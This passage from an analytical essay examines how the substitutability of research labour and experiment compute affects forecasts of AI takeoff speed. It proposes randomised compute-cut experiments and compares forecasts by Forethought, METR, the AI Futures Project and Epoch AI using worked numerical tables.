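That bound depends on how much of the new code is real work. Kwa estimates that developers in an earlier METR trial wrote roughly 1.83 times as many lines of code for a given task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, real code output has risen only about 4.4-fold, and a coding share above 17 per cent implies a σ of at least 0.4 (own arithmetic). Researchers may also produce code because it has become easy or enjoyable, in which case the time they spend on it no longer reflects the code's value. Some of Kwa's colleagues object to drawing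 such large conclusions from one metric.

The elasticity between labour and compute is just as hard to infer from a modest speed-up. Kwa cites a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with the 0.55th power of labour and the 0.45th power of compute. With compute held fixed, a 2.83-fold rise in researchers' output then makes research 1.77 times as fast. Keeping the same weights but setting ρ to −0.4 makes it 1.68 times as fast, only about 5 per cent less. Yet with ρ at −0.4, adding labour can never make research more than about 7 times as fast, whereas Greenblatt's version has no such limit (own arithmetic).

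### Experiments that would separate the two elasticities

Better spending data would be the easiest improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what share of their research spending goes to people, data, experiment compute and running AI systems for research. A few years of these figures would be enough to replace the assumed 1:3 ratio. They would not establish cause and effect, because labs choose their mix of spending for many reasons at once.

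A lab could address that by randomly assigning some research teams much less compute than others and comparing how fast each group makes progress. Under constant returns to scale, cutting a team's compute to a hundredth changes the mix of inputs in the same way as giving it a hundred times the labour, and it costs far less.

The cut has to be large. Suppose that teams' results typically differ by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to compute, and that α is known to be 0.5. Telling a ρ of −0.4 from a ρ of zero would take about nine teams in each group if the lab cut compute to a hundredth, and about 13,000 if it cut compute by half. (All figures in this subsection are own arithmetic, with the usual allowance for chance.)

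A lab that doesn't know α can't measure substitution by cutting compute alone. If α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, a team with a hundredth of its former compute works at 3.9 per cent of its former pace, and the figure is about the same if the production function is Cobb-Douglas with α = 0.7. To tell these cases apart, the lab could cut a third group's labour to a hundredth without changing its compute. That group's pace would fall to 3.9 per cent of its former level in the first case and about 25 per cent in the second. Once AI agents do most of the work, a lab could make this cut by removing agents.

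To separate short-run from long-run substitution, the lab would have to keep the budgets in place and measure the pace of research repeatedly. The table below shows what it might find in the teams whose compute falls to a hundredth, if α is 0.5. In the middle column, the teams reorganise and ρ moves from −0.4 towards zero with an adjustment time of six months.

| Months after the cut | Pace if methods never adapt (ρ = −0.4) | Pace if teams reorganise | Pace if ρ is zero from the start |
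|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10% |
| 6 | 3.9% | 6.8% | 10% |
| 12 | 3.9% | 8.7% | 10% |
| 24 | 3.9% | 9.8% | 10% |

A single measurement after a year would give 8.7 per cent and suggest that compute had never been much of a bottleneck. The early readings are needed to estimate the short-run value.

A team that expects its chips back in a month would probably postpone its large experiments instead of redesigning its methods, so the lab should also randomise how long it promises to keep the budgets. The lab could later restore the compute and see whether the teams that lost it outperform those that never did. If so, they would have found methods that are better with any budget, and part of their recovery would be ordinary progress rather than substitution. The groups would also have to avoid sharing results, since a team with few chips could otherwise recover by copying a team with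 many.

Choosing what to measure is difficult. One candidate is the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Cunningham and colleagues say better algorithms cut this time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Teams can test ideas against this target cheaply, but that may make compute look less important than it is at the frontier. A lab would also need to try the winning ideas in large training runs, which few organisations can afford.

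If randomising compute were too disruptive, a lab could randomise access to AI agents instead, or ask research managers how much progress they would expect with different budgets. Asking managers would be much cheaper, but it would measure their beliefs about substitution, and they have no experience of a hundredfold change either.

Whitfill and Wu wrote in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to estimate σ. Searches up to early October 2026 found no published results from such a trial. Tadepalli's paper, published that month, still cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiment compute could limit AI progress.

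## How far predicted takeoff speeds depend on the choice

Without a reliable measurement of ρ, forecasters have to pick a value, and a wrong one does little harm early in a takeoff but a great deal later. Suppose a lab automates its research and gets no new chips. Its AI systems start with ten times the cognitive labour of its human researchers, and this labour then grows in proportion to the level of software, S. The other assumptions are φ = 0.6, λ = 1 and α = 0.5. The table shows the growth rate of software as a multiple of its rate just before automation. (Figures for this example are own arithmetic throughout.)

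| ρ | S = 1 | S = 10 | S = 100 | S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

On the first day, the top row is about 30 per cent higher than the bottom row. Once software has improved a thousandfold, the top row is 19 times as high as the bottom one. Each tenfold improvement in software makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2.5, but it also gives the lab ten times as much AI labour. If ρ is zero, the extra labour always multiplies research input by 3.2, so progress speeds up. If ρ is negative, each further tenfold rise in labour raises research input by a smaller factor than the one before, and progress slows.

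To turn these rates into durations, suppose software was improving tenfold every two years before automation.

| ρ | First tenfold improvement | Second | Third | Total for a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| −0.2 | 9 months | 12 months | 19 months | 40 months |
| −0.4 | 12 months | 22 months | 48 months | 82 months |

At the old pace, a thousandfold improvement would take 72 months, so the lab with a ρ of −0.4 improves more slowly than if the old trend had continued. But the old trend relied on growing numbers of researchers and chips. AI still helps the lab greatly, since the same staff on the same chips would need about 32 years without it.

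### If substitution gets easier along the way

Suppose the lab starts with a ρ of −0.4 and later finds methods that raise it to zero, with the mix of inputs before automation as the baseline. The thousandfold improvement in software then takes 22 months in total if the change comes after the first tenfold improvement, and 38 months if it comes after the second. In the second case, 34 of the 38 months pass before the change.

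A late change would also look very different to outside observers. Software growth would fall from 2.4 times its old rate to 0.8 times over nearly three years, then jump to five times the old rate. Anyone who fitted a constant ρ to the first three years would have predicted a continued slowdown.

If ρ instead rises gradually, with an adjustment time of one year, the thousandfold improvement takes about 26 months. Software growth stays close to 2.5 times its old rate for the first year, because better methods roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and then rises to 3.8 times by the end. Someone reading the lab's records for the first year would see steady progress, with no obvious sign of a bottleneck or an adjustment.

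### The other assumptions matter as much

The next table starts from the middle case (ρ = −0.2, 40 months in total) and changes one assumption at a time unless stated otherwise. As before, κ is the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the number of useful experiments.

| Change to the middle case | Months for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| ρ = 0 | 16 |
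| ρ = −0.4 | 82 |
| Compute weight α = 0.3 | 12 |
| Compute weight α = 0.7 | 111 |
| φ = 0.8 (ideas get harder to find more slowly) | 19 |
| φ = 0.4 (ideas get harder to find faster) | 98 |
| λ = 0.5 (larger penalty for parallel work) | 122 |
| λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.8 | 53 |
| κ = 0.5 | 12 |
| κ = 1 | 6 |

Lowering the compute weight from 0.5 to 0.3 shortens the time needed more than removing the speed ceiling does. Two forecasters who agree on ρ can therefore disagree by a factor of nine about how long the improvement takes. The table can't show which assumption matters most in general, because that depends on how uncertain each one is, and its ranges are only illustrative.

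The two rows with λ = 0.5 differ because the second keeps the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), at their original value of 2.5. Forethought points out that past data constrain these returns more tightly than λ or φ alone. If a forecaster raises the penalty, φ has to rise as well, or the model will no longer match past research progress. With that correction, the larger penalty adds 13 months instead of 82.

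The choice of which input to hold fixed has the largest effect in the table. When κ is zero, as it would be if only near-frontier experiments counted, moving ρ from 0 to −0.4 increases the time the improvement takes from 16 months to 82. When κ is one, so that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs as fast as AI labour grows, the same change increases it from 5.4 months to 7.0, so the forecast depends little on ρ.

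### Published forecasts on fixed hardware

Forethought claims that the choice between a ρ of −0.2 and 0 matters little at first, while labour is between ten and a thousand times the human contribution. In the worked example, labour grows through this range as software improves a hundredfold, which takes 12 months if ρ is 0 and 21 months if it is −0.2.

In the note, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. His threshold for an explosion was a gain of five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in under a year. He called the percentages very tentative. They are his overall judgement after weighing the arguments about ρ, not simulation results.

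The value of ρ matters most around Davidson's threshold. If automation multiplies cognitive labour by 900, as in Forethought's simulation, and the other assumptions of the worked example hold, a 100,000-fold improvement in software takes 2.4 months at a ρ of 0, 19 months at −0.1, and 8.5 years at −0.2. The last two figures would fall to 8 months and 3.5 years if software had been doubling every three months before automation. Either way, software progress would meet the threshold easily at some values in Davidson's preferred range for ρ and miss it by years at others. A range as wide as 10 to 40 per cent is reasonable for someone that uncertain about ρ.

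Davidson and Houlden's later simulation produces a distribution of outcomes, but with σ fixed at one. It gives a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 40 per cent chance of fitting that much into four months. For more than ten years of progress, the chances are 20 per cent and about 10 per cent. A year of AI progress here means a year of combined progress in chips and software at recent rates. The simulation assumes that software provided half of that, so three years of AI progress means six years of software progress.

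The simulation's starting speed may include some of the compute bottleneck. Its median initial speed-up is 8, while the authors' Cobb-Douglas calculation gives 15. Repeating that calculation with a ρ of −0.2 gives 7.5 (own arithmetic), close to the median. But this match is a coincidence, because the authors chose the median by comparing several methods, including surveys of AI researchers, and by allowing for easy improvements that earlier AI systems would already have found.

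Progress after that first jump depends heavily on ρ. If software kept improving at eight times its old rate, it would double 32 times in the first year, which is four years of AI progress by the simulation's measure. With a ρ of −0.2 and the authors' median values for the other parameters, progress would start almost as fast but slow down quickly, and software would double about 14 times, equivalent to 1.8 years of progress (own arithmetic). This is more than the nine doublings in the earlier software-only example because Davidson and Houlden apply the parallel penalty to the number of AI researchers but not to their thinking speed.

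So a fairly mild bottleneck moves the median case from above the three-year mark to below it. The 60 per cent figure would probably fall a lot if the simulation drew ρ from Forethought's preferred range, though some draws would still pass the mark because of a large initial speed-up or high returns to research.

Davidson and Houlden tested two other changes to the simulation. The first, allowing for the time needed to retrain each new generation of AI, had almost no effect. The second made AI research speed up gradually over five years instead of jumping when full automation arrives, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rose from 17 to 32 per cent. They attribute this rise mainly to the parameter values used with the second change, which put the median returns to research at 1.7 instead of 1.2 and the limits of software three orders of magnitude further away. The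 result is little help in judging whether a gradual start gives labs time to adapt to scarce compute, because σ stays at one in both versions.

### When the supply of chips grows

Most companies would keep buying chips during a takeoff, which makes ρ less important. If the lab in the worked example increases its stock of chips 2.6-fold every year, and both AI labour and experiment compute grow in proportion, the thousandfold improvement takes about 11 months if ρ is 0, 18 months if it is −0.2 and 25 months if it is −0.4. The slowest case takes about 2.4 times as long as the fastest, rather than five times as long, as it does on fixed hardware. New chips speed up the slowest case most because they have more time to accumulate.

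The growth rate of 2.6 comes from METR's simpler timelines model, which assumes that rate until 2029. The model sets ρ to zero. Thomas Kwa defends this choice by arguing that the ratio of labour to compute changes at most 100-fold over the forecast period. The model's median date for automating 99 per cent of AI research is mid-2032.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, that date slips most if ideas get harder to find more quickly, or if AI needs larger gains in capability to automate each further share of the work. Yet even a φ of 0.1 moves the median date only to 2034. Varying labour's weight relative to compute between 0.12 and 0.35 has only a modest effect. Kwa explains that labour and compute are both growing quickly, so progress continues whichever gets more weight.

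That finding doesn't apply to a lab with a fixed stock of chips, where the weight on compute made a ninefold difference in the example above. Kwa also says his model forecasts when automation will arrive, not the takeoff that follows. In his fastest simulations, the number of AI and human coders grows faster than the supply of chips, and he says the ratio of compute to labour affects these simulations most. The choice of ρ therefore matters more for the scenarios that lead to a fast takeoff than for his median date.

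The AI Futures Project forecasts takeoff with a model in which the supply of compute grows. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26 per cent chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 per cent chance in under three years. According to Kwa's summary, the median simulation takes five years. The model gives less weight to both very fast and very slow takeoffs than the group's earlier AI 2027 model, which assumed no new compute during takeoff. The group attributes this difference to modelling growth in the compute supply.

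Changing the date on which takeoff starts shows how much these chips matter. In a forum discussion of the model, one user changed how quickly AI's coding abilities improve, and the time to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. Another participant raised a different parameter until the Automated Coder arrived almost as late as in the first user's run, and takeoff again took just over four years. He concluded that both parameters affect the length of takeoff mainly by changing when it starts, since compute grows more slowly in later years.

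According to Kwa's notes on the sensitivity analysis, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. Several other parameters can also lengthen it to more than six and a half years, including the two judgements behind the compute bottleneck: how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress, and the most that unlimited coding labour could speed it up.

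It matters a lot whether the ceiling is nearer 2 or 20, but differences among the higher values in its wide range matter little. Suppose a tenfold cut in compute slows research 2.7-fold and the lab has 10,000 times as many coders as today. Its experiment throughput would then be 2.0 times today's with a ceiling of 2, 3.9 times with a ceiling of 20, and 4.1 times with a ceiling of 201 (own arithmetic). Better taste multiplies all of these figures, which helps explain why taste affects the result so much.

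Lifland raised his own forecast to a 30 per cent chance of takeoff in under a year and a 60 per cent chance in under three years. He cites the possible shift to research that needs less compute, as well as the automation of hardware research and the wider economy, which he says is why he adjusted more at longer durations. He was also allowing for errors in the model, so we can't work out from these changes how much faster he thinks a shift in research methods would make takeoff.

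The median takeoff in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* is 3.6 years, assuming that full automation happens before 2100. Davidson wrote that the model's CES function gives a slower takeoff than Cobb-Douglas would, because the tasks that AI can't yet do become a tighter bottleneck. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can change the parameters and see the effect. The site's main alternative set of simulations lowers the compute needed to automate every task but leaves the substitution parameters unchanged, so the difference between the two sets doesn't measure the effect of ρ.

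Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reports economic growth at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 per cent a year while AI is automating work, with most of the acceleration happening over roughly a decade. Even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the model predicts enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Epoch AI was still examining how robust the results were, but it couldn't have tested ρ between researchers and experiments, because GATE has no such parameter. The technical paper says that the part of the model that turns investment into effective compute can easily be used in other models. If several takeoff models shared this part, differences in chip supply would no longer obscure the effect of their other assumptions.

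### Which durations can be compared

The published forecasts below measure different things, and only some of the gaps between them have anything to do with substitution.

| Forecast | What it measures | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Time from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks | Grows | Median of 3.6 years |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's parameters | Time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence | Grows | 26 per cent chance of under 1 year, 43 per cent of under 3 |
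| Forethought's simulation | Progress in one year after full automation of AI research | Fixed | About 60 per cent chance of more than 3 years' progress |
| Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks | Five orders of magnitude of effective training compute in under a year | Fixed | 10 to 40 per cent chance |

The similar percentages in the first two rows are no evidence that the models agree about bottlenecks, because the forecasts cover different periods. Davidson's own forecast in 2023 gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeoff in under a year, and the AI Futures Project's model gave 26 per cent. Davidson's takeoff could begin well before AI has automated coding, and it ends when AI can do every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project's takeoff ends when AI is far beyond the best humans. Someone could accept both forecasts and expect the two periods to follow one another with some overlap.

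Forethought's two forecasts are easier to compare, because both keep hardware fixed and Davidson worked on both. The simulation assumes that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so five orders of magnitude correspond to five years of progress. Its chance of at least that much progress in one year must lie between its figures for ten years' and three years' progress, or roughly 20 to 60 per cent. The note's 10 to 40 per cent is somewhat lower, as expected from a forecast that allows for ρ below zero. But the simulation starts with AI that has already automated research, while the note doesn't specify a starting speed, so even this gap doesn't isolate the effect of ρ.

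A fair test would run one model twice with the same start point, end point and chip supply, changing only ρ. The modeller would also have to decide what else to keep the same. In the example where labour grows 900-fold, if the compute weight stays at 0.5 while ρ falls from −0.1 to −0.2, the speed ceiling drops from 1,024 to 32 and the 100,000-fold improvement takes 8.5 years instead of 19 months. If the ceiling stays at 1,024 instead, the compute weight has to fall to 0.25, and the improvement takes only about five months (own arithmetic). The lower ρ then makes takeoff faster, because halving the weight on compute makes extra labour more valuable long before the lab nears its ceiling.
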